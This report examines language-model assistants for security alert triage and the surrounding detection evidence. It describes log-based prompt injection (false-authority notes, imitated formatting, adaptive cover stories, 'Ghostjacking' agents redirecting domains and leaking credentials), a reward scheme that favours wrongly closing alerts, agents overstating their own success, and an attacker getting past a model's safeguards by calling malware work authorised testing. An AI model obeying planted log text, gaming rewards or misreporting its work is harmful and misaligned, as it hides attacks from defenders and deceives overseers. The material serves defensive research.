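Security vendors now offer language models to sort a detector's true alarms from its false ones. In one simulation from November 2026, such models closed about 90% of the false alarms, taking a few seconds over each. They also closed many true alarms even when nobody was trying to fool them, and in several experiments attackers did further harm by planting text in the logs.

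### What the assistants do

In triage, a security analyst either closes each alert or escalates it for a closer look. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so a wrong closure lets the attack continue unseen. A needless escalation only takes up some of an analyst's time.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a typical assistant. For each alert, the model received up to 25 related events and some background, such as who owned the machine. It returned a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the verdict was "benign" and the score was at least 0.7, the software closed the alert.

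Other assistants, called agents, choose their own log searches. Some can also run commands, for example to isolate a machine, change a setting or install a different version of a program.

### From planted text to a closed alert

Prompt injection through logs takes no password and no access to the internal network, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, explain.

Suppose an intruder probes a company's web server for weaknesses. Each request has a field that names the visitor's browser, and the visitor can write anything there. The intruder writes a sentence saying that the probe is authorised maintenance. The server records it word for word, and a detector correctly raises an alert. The assistant then passes the log entries to the model along with its instructions. If the model treats the sentence as fact, it labels the alert benign and the software closes it.

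An assistant that only returns verdicts can still cause a missed attack. An assistant that can read passwords or internal files and send data out can leak a secret. One that can change settings can take a harmful action with its own permissions, and other security software may allow the action because the assistant is an authorised user.

### Accuracy and speed without planted text

Tsegai and colleagues tested alert triage on four days of recorded office-network activity that included a staged attack. They gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack, and let the agents search the logs. Five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

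The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking a model to review its own answer made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

The team then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and another judges the dispute. The system needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, slightly better than the new system, though nobody could have known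 this in advance. The sample also barely tests how the agents would handle an intruder who had got past the web server, since only two alerts concerned someone gaining higher privileges.

Canale used a more varied test, with 26 types of attack on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. In a two-day run, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Triage by Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 3.3 a day, and triage by a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, cut them to 2.7. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and the smaller model did so for 17 (44%). A vendor could truthfully advertise a cut of about 90% in false alarms for either model without mentioning the attacks it dismissed.

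The models took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost less than one cent per alert. Canale also simulated letting the model's verdicts trigger containment automatically. Among contained attacks, the median time to containment was 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a human reviewed every alert, and human reviews fell from 76 a day to six. However, the automatic system contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 for the human process, and two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity.

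Other evidence of a benefit is limited. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a test on six alerts in which a language model raised recall from 75% to 100%, a difference of one alert, and cut simulated triage time from 7.5 to 6 minutes.

Extra training does not necessarily make a model more careful. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts, and the model then wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not seen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised that share to between 43% and 86% in six runs. The reward scheme may explain the increase. Closing an alert earned 1 point if the alert was false and lost 1 if it was a real attack, while sending it to review earned 0 points if it was false and 0.5 if it was real. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and reviewing it earns 0.5*p*.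 Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model could maximise its score by closing alerts to which it assigned a one-in-three chance of being real.

### Planted text that hides an attack

Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial log entries for attacks such as password guessing and planted text in them. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions never got an attack labelled benign, but a false note claiming to be from security staff succeeded 68% of the time.

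Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the planted text imitated the log's formatting, so that the entry appeared to end and be followed by an official verdict, 96% of the summaries left out the attack or played it down. These summaries rarely included an explicit "benign" label, so software that checked only for that label would have missed the problem.

Success rates for attacks that plant text in logs vary widely between studies. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83.4% across three commercial models. Splitting the planted text over several log entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, still worked 76.4% of the time. *The blind sentinel* (Emerging Evaluations Project) reports 16.1% over 2,250 runs with five open models that summarised logs. The studies used different models, texts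 and definitions of success, so their figures don't predict how a particular product would perform.

Canale's test is more informative about current models because the attacker could adapt. The triage models had instructions to treat every log field as untrusted. Fixed commands planted in the logs led the smaller Gemini model to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none. Another language model then wrote cover stories, such as an approved emergency repair, and tried again whenever one failed. Within eight attempts, it got the smaller model to close 56% of the cases that model would otherwise have escalated. It got Gemini 4 to close 17%, all at the first attempt.

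An outside attacker would rarely see the verdicts, so the first-attempt rates, 22% for the smaller model and 17% for Gemini 4, are probably more realistic. The smaller model also mistakenly closed 19 of the 46 attacks in this test before anyone planted a cover story, more than the attacker's cover stories hid.

*ALIBI* (2026) argues that cover stories can fool models that analyse suspicious files even when direct commands fail, because a model can accept a cover story without disobeying its instructions. It cites a real malware sample from 2025 that contained a blunt command, which the model recognised and refused. *ALIBI*'s attack instead describes the file as a legitimate security tool and gives harmless reasons for its suspicious functions. The model follows its instructions and reasons in an orderly way, but reaches the wrong conclusion.

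Most of these experiments gave the planted text directly to the model, but real logging systems may shorten or re-encode it first. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, tested which fields survive a real company's logging system and reach the agents. The abstract gives no success rates.

### Planted text that triggers an action or leaks a secret

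The best-documented test of harmful actions involved agents that repair cloud software, which work much like security agents. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (first released in August 2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sent faulty requests to three test applications so that the error logs would include text they had chosen. The text gave a false cause for the errors and a harmful "fix", such as reverting to a software version with a known security hole.

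Pasquini and colleagues tried every combination of two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), three applications and three harmful fixes, with five runs of each. The agent proposed the harmful fix in 90% of the 180 runs. Each proposal counted as a success, so the 90% is not a rate of completed break-ins. Ten standard prompt-injection texts, tested on the easiest target, all failed. Pasquini and colleagues expect the method to work on security agents too, but they did not test any.

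*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often AI agents tried to run commands planted in cloud logs. Shah gave eight models that could investigate and fix problems logs containing 32 planted texts, some of them meant to steal data or credentials. The test software intercepted every command. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of its 160 trials.

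The attacker did not cause all of this behaviour. Llama also tried dangerous commands on 44% of harmless logs, apparently because it treated old repair notes as orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried none on harmless logs, but in 19% of the attack trials it tried a dangerous command that it had come up with itself, so the planted text sometimes affected the model even when it refused the planted command.

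Four months later, the startup Tenet Security reported a 90% success rate in attacks on Claude Code, a programming agent, running the same Sonnet 4.6. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the attack. A firewall from Cloudflare, a company that handles about a fifth of web traffic, blocks a malicious request and logs it word for word. When an analyst asks the agent to review the blocked request, the agent follows the instructions planted in it, redirects the company's domain to the attacker and reports the issue as resolved. A related attack through the monitoring service Datadog made the agent leak cloud credentials.

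The difference between zero and 90% for one model probably has to do with how the attackers wrote their texts. Shah used a fixed set written by hand. Tenet also had an AI agent rewrite an attack after each refusal, using the refusal to work out what wording the target would accept. It is unclear whether the Cloudflare attack was made this way.

Tenet sells protection against such attacks, and the claims about how many companies are at risk should be read with caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but that seems to be the share that use the affected platforms. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the researchers found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, six of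 them in the Fortune 500.

### Separating data from instructions

The easiest defence to add is to mark every log field as data and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. Pandey and Bhujang tested this defence alone, with a filter that removes suspicious phrases, and with a fixed set of permitted answers instead of the filter. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the two kinds of planted text that worked best.

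| Task | Planted text | No defence | Fields marked | Marked and filtered | Marked, fixed answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label | Imitated formatting | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summarise | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summarise | Imitated formatting | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommend | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommend | Imitated formatting | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

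With its strongest defence, the paper reports an average attack success rate of 11.8%, but that average includes two kinds of attack that hardly ever worked even without a defence. For the two kinds shown in the table, which worked more often, the defence lowers the average from about 51% to 24%. Limiting the model to fixed answers can't solve the problem because the planted text still reaches the model and can influence which answer it picks. When Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, firmer instructions and checks on the output, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

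Software that scans for prompt injection missed most of the texts planted in logs. Two of the three scanners that Pasquini and colleagues tried missed every text, and the third caught 15%. In Shah's test, Microsoft's scanner caught one of 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log.

Removing the attacker's words altogether worked much better. Pasquini and colleagues sent a marker string through every input they could find, noted where it appeared in the logs, and built templates that replace those fields with neutral placeholders. This stopped all their attacks. The agent succeeded at ordinary repair tasks in 17 of 36 runs, down from 18.

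This defence would probably hinder security triage more than it hinders repair. A repair agent seldom needs to know what a user typed, but an analyst often does, because the text of a web request may be the main evidence of an attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model still receives text from outsiders, but the text is shortened, clearly marked and kept separate from what the cloud provider recorded itself. This should help against commands and imitated formatting, but a short cover story could still convince the model, even if it is clearly marked.

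### Permissions and human approval

Limiting what an agent can do is more dependable than giving it instructions. When Shah told the agents to report problems without fixing them, most models stopped running the planted commands, but Llama still tried to run them in 30% of trials. An agent that has no tool for changing settings can't change them, whatever it reads. Tenet's Cloudflare attack needed an agent that could both read the logs and change the domain's settings.

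IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends that log-reading agents have read-only access and their own accounts with minimal rights, and that a person approve high-impact changes. An agent with read-only access can still leak secrets if it can send data out, so Tenet also advises blocking outbound connections by default. None of these limits prevents missed attacks, because an agent can misjudge an alert whatever its permissions.

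Human approval is a sensible requirement, but none of these experiments measured how often people would reject a planted fix. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact software version in use, to the false explanation. An approver who checked those details would find them correct and might then approve the fix. It would be safer to show the approver the original log entry and mark the parts an outsider wrote.

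### A second check by fixed rules

A fixed rule can also limit which alerts the model may close. Canale computed a risk score for each alert with a formula that combined all the signals about linked people, machines and programs. Alerts that scored 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, as did certain rare and severe signals. The model could close the rest only if its confidence was at least 90%.

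Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 from analysts and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it hid four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. An adaptive attacker used cover stories to try to hide seven attacks and failed each time.

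Canale credits the rules with making the model usable, but most of the improvement seems to have come from better detectors. These raised several alerts for each attack, so an attack could stay visible after the model had wrongly closed one of them. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks visible with the earlier detectors and 67% with the better ones, and the number of false alarms was the same. The limits on closing alerts kept only four more attacks visible across all three periods.

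The confidence requirement is the weakest of the rules because it relies on the model's own estimate. The small model that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the requirement never stopped it from closing an alert. One version of the model hid 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it.

### What might differ in a plant

These experiments used office networks, cloud services or artificial logs rather than OT settings, so their success rates don't directly apply to a power station or waterworks.

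Attackers may find it harder to insert text close to the machinery, where messages are mostly numbers and short codes. But plants also have remote-access systems, engineering workstations and web-based control screens, which log text from users much as office systems do. An attacker could insert text in those logs and hope the assistant used it to explain an alarm from the process.

The benefits may also be smaller at many plants, which collect little more than one kind of log. Canale's simulated company recorded 35 kinds and could link nearly every event to a person or machine. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with only one kind of log, the same methods detected a staged intrusion just once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

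## Evidence from commercial security products in use

Most detectors in the laboratory studies were models that researchers had trained themselves. A commercial product usually also contains signatures, fixed rules and a link to the vendor, who can update it at any time. These additions may stop an attack that fools the learned model, but they can also fail in their own ways. Public cases show that attackers can get past commercial products and that a faulty product can disable the computers it protects, but not how often either happens.

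The best-documented cases involve antivirus and EDR software for Windows computers, which in a plant means workstations and control-room machines rather than PLCs.

### The 2019 Cylance bypass

Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product built around a neural network. The product measured about 7,000 features of a program and gave the program a score from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced a simple change that made most malicious programs look harmless without affecting what they did. The firm's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the change worked on the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and, in its strongest form, on 88.54% of a larger set of 384.

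The model ran on the customer's own computer, so Skylight could copy it and score files as often as it liked. It also got an exact score each time, which is more useful to an attacker than a yes or no. The researchers found that the model gave a lot of weight to some features that were easy to alter. They suspected that this bias arose when Cylance tried to stop the model from flagging certain legitimate programs, in which case the fix for false alarms would have made real attacks easier to hide.

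SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the description of the bypass as "universal" and measured a 50% success rate in its own tests. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that handles reports of software flaws, concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. According to Loeb's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (2019), Skylight had published its findings without first warning Cylance.

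Cylance released a fix three days after the announcement. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said the problem was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published method, but thought the remaining features almost certainly gave attackers enough scope to find another. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

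The advisory also warned that other products with learned models probably shared the weakness, though it reported no known public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make them harder to disguise. Later that year, Pierazzi and colleagues' experiments on Android malware suggested that this structure was not much of an obstacle, since adding harmless code fooled even a hardened detector. Both Skylight and the advisory recommended combining learned models with older methods such as signatures and rules.

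### The malware laboratory that Sophos found

Skylight's researchers had to study one product by hand. In May 2026 the security company Sophos found an attacker who had given much of this work to about a dozen AI agents. The agents wrote malware and tested it against endpoint products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that the agents produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 evasion techniques. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. People directed the work and reviewed the results.

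The attacker apparently got past the model's safeguards by describing the project as authorised security testing. Sophos told Help Net Security that it had contacted Anthropic about the case (*Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, 2026).

Sophos' own product exposed the laboratory when malicious files set off alerts on an unfamiliar computer that had appeared in a customer's Sophos account, according to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*. The agents reported that most early attempts failed but that, after revisions, nearly all the modules evaded the EDR products. Sophos found that the test records did not fully support this claim, and it could not explain the discrepancy. It is therefore unclear how many of the 70 techniques tried actually worked.

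The evidence is weakest for Microsoft's product. The opening letter of the Sophos report describes a separate test machine for it, but the report's case study lists one machine with Sophos, one with CrowdStrike and one with no EDR.

The same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data. Sophos says the operator used the laboratory's output in these attacks, but doesn't say which security products the victims had or whether those products raised an alarm, so it isn't clear that evasion caused the damage. Sophos sells one of the tested products, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that the malware evaded that product. The doubt may still be justified, because agents can overstate their success when they report on their own work.

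### Cheap testing and query access

In many laboratory studies, the attacker can query the detector thousands of times. This is unrealistic inside a plant, but much less so for an endpoint product that anyone can buy and test in private before approaching the victim.

Attackers can get past a product even with a low success rate if each attempt takes little effort. Suppose each new version of a program has a 2% chance of getting past the product. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 versions succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real versions resemble each other, which lowers this probability, but learning from each failure raises it. Agents reduce the effort each attempt takes. Sophos says that agents cut the testing cycle from weeks to days, although it gives no detailed timings.

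Private testing is still risky for the attacker, because many products send information about suspicious files to the vendor. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025) examined 14 business endpoint products, including products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. All of them sent data about the computer to the vendor, and some uploaded whole files. All could also work offline, so an attacker could disconnect the test machine, but would then be testing the product without any help it normally gets from the vendor's servers.

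A program that evades the attacker's test copy may still be detected by the victim's copy, which might have different settings or newer rules. The difference between copies is a greater obstacle with process detectors, because a purchased copy has not been trained on data from the victim's plant.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's EDR software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that the failure disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare around the world.

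CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 crash to a file of detection rules written by its engineers, rather than to its learned models. The company could send out this file without changing the software. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never looked for it. A rule in the July update required a particular value, so the software tried to read an item that wasn't there. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

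Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch, partly because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st item and the program that checked new rules was written on the assumption that all 21 would be available. CrowdStrike then released the file without a gradual rollout. A control room's main and backup computers could both have crashed if they ran the same software, an example of common-cause failure. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines online had returned to about 99% of its usual level.

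CrowdStrike then changed how it releases rules. It sends new rules first to a small test group and then to larger groups, checking for crashes or surges in false alarms before each step. Customers can choose when and where to install them. CrowdStrike also added checks for missing inputs, hired two outside firms to review its code and, as SecurityWeek reported, promised to work with Microsoft on safer access to the kernel. These changes should limit the damage from a similar mistake, but they apply to only one vendor.

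A plant that delays updates by a week goes without the newest detection rules for that week. This is probably worth it for a control-room computer, because such a machine runs a small, stable set of programs.

### Independent tests of industrial monitoring products

An operator choosing an OT monitoring product would want to know its recall, its false-alarm rate and how well it finds an intruder who is trying to hide. The main public tests have mostly measured other things.

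MITRE ran the best-known test in 2021. The US non-profit, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, imitated Triton, malware that targets the safety systems of industrial plants. It tested products from Armis, Claroty, Dragos, Microsoft and the Institute for Information Industry, all of which paid to take part. The vendors' own staff acted as the defenders, according to Security Magazine.

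Peterson (2021), an OT security specialist, reviewed the results of the attack, which MITRE had divided into 25 steps and 100 substeps. Each of the four commercial products had "visibility" of at least 90% of the substeps on which MITRE scored it. A product had visibility of a substep if it identified suspicious activity or merely recorded relevant data, so the figure does not measure recall. MITRE scored Claroty's product on only 50 substeps because the product analysed only network traffic.

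Peterson considered the attack easy to detect because it reprogrammed controllers and opened new connections from outside the plant. Vendors also knew the scenario in advance. MITRE deliberately published no ranking, but Microsoft announced in *Microsoft scores highest in threat visibility coverage for MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* (pneray, 2021) that it had come first, with 96% of substeps visible.

MITRE does not seem to have run a second industrial round. It has continued to test office security products, and one of those tests showed why false alarms need measuring. The head of MITRE's programme said that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. The round published in December 2025 covered cloud systems and espionage. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that participation fell from 19 vendors to 11. Kovacs reports that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and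 SentinelOne withdrew, saying that the tests took too many resources.

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has tested monitoring products on simulated energy networks. *Second Cohort of Clean Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator Continues System Visibility Evaluations* (Daugherty, 2024) describes a test of Asimily, which uses machine learning to classify devices. The laboratory measured how many devices Asimily identified, how much traffic it added, and whether it reported unexpected devices. Asimily found every device whose traffic it could sample, but this result does not cover other devices. The laboratory did not test whether Asimily could detect a hidden intruder.

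*StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the test operators need. It reports a competition in which 12 teams, nine of them from security companies, broke into copies of a simulated company. Each copy had an office network and an OT network with a virtual PLC that controlled a water pump. The detection products were a commercial EDR, a commercial network monitor and two free tools, Wazuh and Suricata. Teams lost points for every alert, but they saw the alerts almost immediately and could start again, so they could learn what each product missed.

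Eleven of 32 attack techniques set off no alert in any of the seven configurations tested. Before the competition, the researchers had tested their planned attacks by hand, and the free tools with custom rules had detected all of them. The results probably differed largely because the teams could adapt. For example, the EDR flagged a command issued with one tool but missed the same command issued with another.

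Eight teams took over the office network, but only one put the PLC into an unsafe state without being given passwords. That team focused on reaching the PLC rather than hiding, and came last for stealth on the office network. The competition is therefore good evidence that skilled people can move through an office network with few alerts, but much weaker evidence that they can reach the machinery unnoticed. Conditions also favoured the attackers, because the researchers turned off automatic blocking and the teams started from a computer that the EDR did not fully monitor.

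In the paper's detailed results, 68–95% of Wazuh's alerts were false, compared with at most 14% of Suricata's and 22–33% of the commercial network monitor's. The Suricata results don't support the paper's summary, which gives both free tools a false-positive rate (the share of alerts that were false) above 90%. None of the commercial EDR's alerts were false, but the simulated company had almost no ordinary staff activity that could have triggered false alerts.

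Detectors that learn a network's normal behaviour were largely missing from the competition. Darktrace and ExtraHop declined to take part because their products need about 500 devices to learn a useful baseline. The objection is reasonable, but it also raises doubts about how well such products would work at a small waterworks.

### Why public evidence is thin

Kern and colleagues could not name the commercial products because of the vendors' licence terms. Many software licences forbid customers to publish test results without permission. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, such terms go back to 1983, when Oracle changed its licence after a conference paper compared seven database systems, including Oracle's. A recent example is Trellix's *End User License Agreement* (2026), which bars customers from publishing performance or benchmark tests of its security software without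 written permission.

These terms might not hold up in court. A New York court ruled that the security company Network Associates could not stop people from publishing tests, as eWeek's *Score One for Benchmarks* reports. In 2017 CrowdStrike sued to stop the test laboratory NSS from publishing a review, and its main arguments failed, according to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017). But a small laboratory may not be able to afford to defend such a case, even if it would win. Wheeler (2017), in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal*, argues that many researchers never start a comparison because they know they won't be able to publish it.

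Secrecy also makes products hard to examine from outside. All 14 endpoint products in the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce study were closed source, and few of the vendors consistently published security advisories or audit results. Operators have reason not to name a product that missed an intruder, since doing so could help the next attacker. Successes are easier to publicise, such as when EDR stopped destructive software at a Polish plant.

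Even an operator that disclosed everything could not report a product's true recall, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. Sophos could document its case only because the attacker left the development files on a machine Sophos could examine.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many intrusions went undetected by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose a product catches 20 intrusions and a separate forensic review finds 15, including 10 that the product also caught. The product therefore caught two-thirds of the intrusions found by the review. If it caught the same share of all intrusions, there were about 30 in total. The two methods together found 25, which leaves about five that both missed. However, this calculation assumes that evading one method doesn't make an intruder more likely to evade the other. A careful intruder is likely to evade both, so the real number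 of missed intrusions would probably be higher.

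## What recent attacks on power and water show

Investigators have published detailed accounts of attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 and on US water utilities in 2026. Most of the attackers got in through equipment that anyone could reach from the internet, often using default passwords. At one plant, security software halted a program that was destroying data. None of the accounts describes an attacker fooling an AI detector, but most mention no detector that the attacker would have had to fool.

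### The Polish attacks of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of three national teams that handle cyber incidents, calls this the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, the attacks that Poland disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. CERT Polska disclosed the attack on the smaller heat plant later and has not attributed it.

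The attacks happened on the same day and shared some methods, so comparing the sites is useful, although the sites differed in much more than their defences.

### The large heat plant and its EDR

The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, an intruder was in its network by May 2025. The intruder took over a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and passwords on a Windows network, and looked closely at machines whose names included "scada", a common term for supervisory control systems. Nearly a month after the takeover, the plant's EDR flagged a likely attempt to steal passwords from a computer's memory. The intruder carried on and copied the network's entire account database in the second half of July.

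CERT Polska does not say whether anyone read the alarm. It came at least five months before the destructive attack, which left time to remove the intruder and change every password.

In late 2025 an intruder was active again, using remote-access accounts that needed only a password. CERT Polska could not confirm that this was the same intruder, though the pattern suggests one long operation. The EDR recorded traces of a public hacking toolkit, and the antivirus software quarantined a file of copied memory, but the intruder still copied the account database again.

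On 29 December the attackers used a domain controller to distribute DynoWiper, a program that overwrites and deletes files. The antivirus software did not recognise it, but the EDR stopped it with canary files, which trigger an alert as soon as a program starts to change them. By then DynoWiper had started on more than 100 machines, so some data was probably lost. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly different version, which also failed. Among other changes, it paused for five seconds between overwriting files and deleting them, possibly to get past the EDR, though CERT Polska doesn't explain the pause.

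The attackers did destroy some data another way, by starting a server from a separate copy of Linux and overwriting parts of its disks. Any EDR software installed in the server's usual operating system would not have been running, so it probably could not have intervened.

The case is better evidence for automatic blocking than for AI. The earlier alarm depended on someone acting on it, whereas the block took effect while DynoWiper was still running. CERT Polska doesn't name the EDR product or say whether it used AI. It may well have, but monitoring canary files doesn't require a learned model, because a fixed rule can stop any program that changes them. DynoWiper also contained nothing to hide it from antivirus software, so the attack did not test how well the EDR resists evasion.

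### The wind and solar farms

Each farm connects to the grid at a substation, which usually has no staff. A controller there reports to the grid operator and carries out remote commands. At every affected farm, the firewall accepted logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry often reuse passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many farms.

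Many devices behind the firewalls still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded damaged software onto some controllers, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They also reset communication devices and gave them unreachable network addresses, which slowed repairs. Some controllers could have checked new software for the manufacturer's digital signature, but nobody had switched the check on. A known flaw might have let the attackers bypass it anyway.

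Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating because the ruined controllers handled only communication and remote control. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too.

CERT Polska describes no detection at the farms, although the attackers' earlier activity could have been detected. On 8 December, three weeks before the attack, they changed security settings on a control-screen computer. On 25 December they scanned the network and tried to log in at every farm that used one make of controller.

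The attackers also ran DynoWiper on control-screen computers at some farms. The program damaged data on computers where the factory password still worked, but where someone had changed it, the attackers failed to guess the new one and did no damage. Changing the password cost almost nothing and protected these computers from the same program that the EDR stopped at the heat plant. It would have helped less at the heat plant, where the attackers already had administrators' accounts.

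A senior minister said in January that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record. CERT Polska, however, says the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The two statements may not conflict, because the minister's number is close to the number of customers of the large heat plant, while CERT Polska's calculation covers only the farms. CERT Polska doesn't estimate what would have happened to the heating if DynoWiper had finished running.

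### The smaller heat plant

The attack on a second heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, had worse effects. Poland's prime minister mentioned in January that the attackers had hit two such plants, according to The Hacker News (2026), but CERT Polska did not publish the details until 8 August.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm. From the farm's firewall, the attackers reached a cellular router and then a private cellular network that the local grid operator uses to communicate with remote equipment. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. One device, a PLC at the heat plant, still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's control systems. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used a private cellular network in this way.

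The attackers explored the plant for about a week. They tried and failed to log in to its firewall, scanned the network on a Sunday eight days before the attack, and connected to three Siemens PLCs on Christmas Day. Logs recorded much of this, but CERT Polska mentions no alarm, and no IDS or EDR at the plant. A network detector or a simple rule listing the devices each PLC may contact would probably have flagged the scan, because a PLC normally communicates with only a few devices.

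On 29 December the attackers became active at about 5:30 a.m. They stopped the Siemens PLCs and set new passwords on them, which shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use. Staff began recovery at about 7:30, resetting the PLCs to factory settings and loading saved copies of their programs. The attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10 and could perhaps have stopped the PLCs again, but CERT Polska doesn't report that they tried. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

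### The 2026 attacks on US infrastructure

In April 2026, seven US government bodies warned that hackers linked to Iran were tampering with programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at water, energy and local-government sites, and they updated the warning on 22 July. FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers who copied programs from PLCs exposed to the internet, altered the programs and changed the values shown on operators' screens. At one site, the altered program kept equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to the operators.

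Of these cases, this one is closest to the hidden attacks in the theory of process detectors, because the attackers made the operators' information unreliable. But they did so by rewriting the PLC's program, so they didn't need to craft readings that would fool a learned model. A process detector would probably have needed a sensor independent of the altered PLC to notice the danger, but the warning doesn't mention one at any of the sites.

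FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports a larger wave of incidents, at water utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers changed the PLCs' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment connected to them. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. A loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, so a town may have to tell residents to boil their water.

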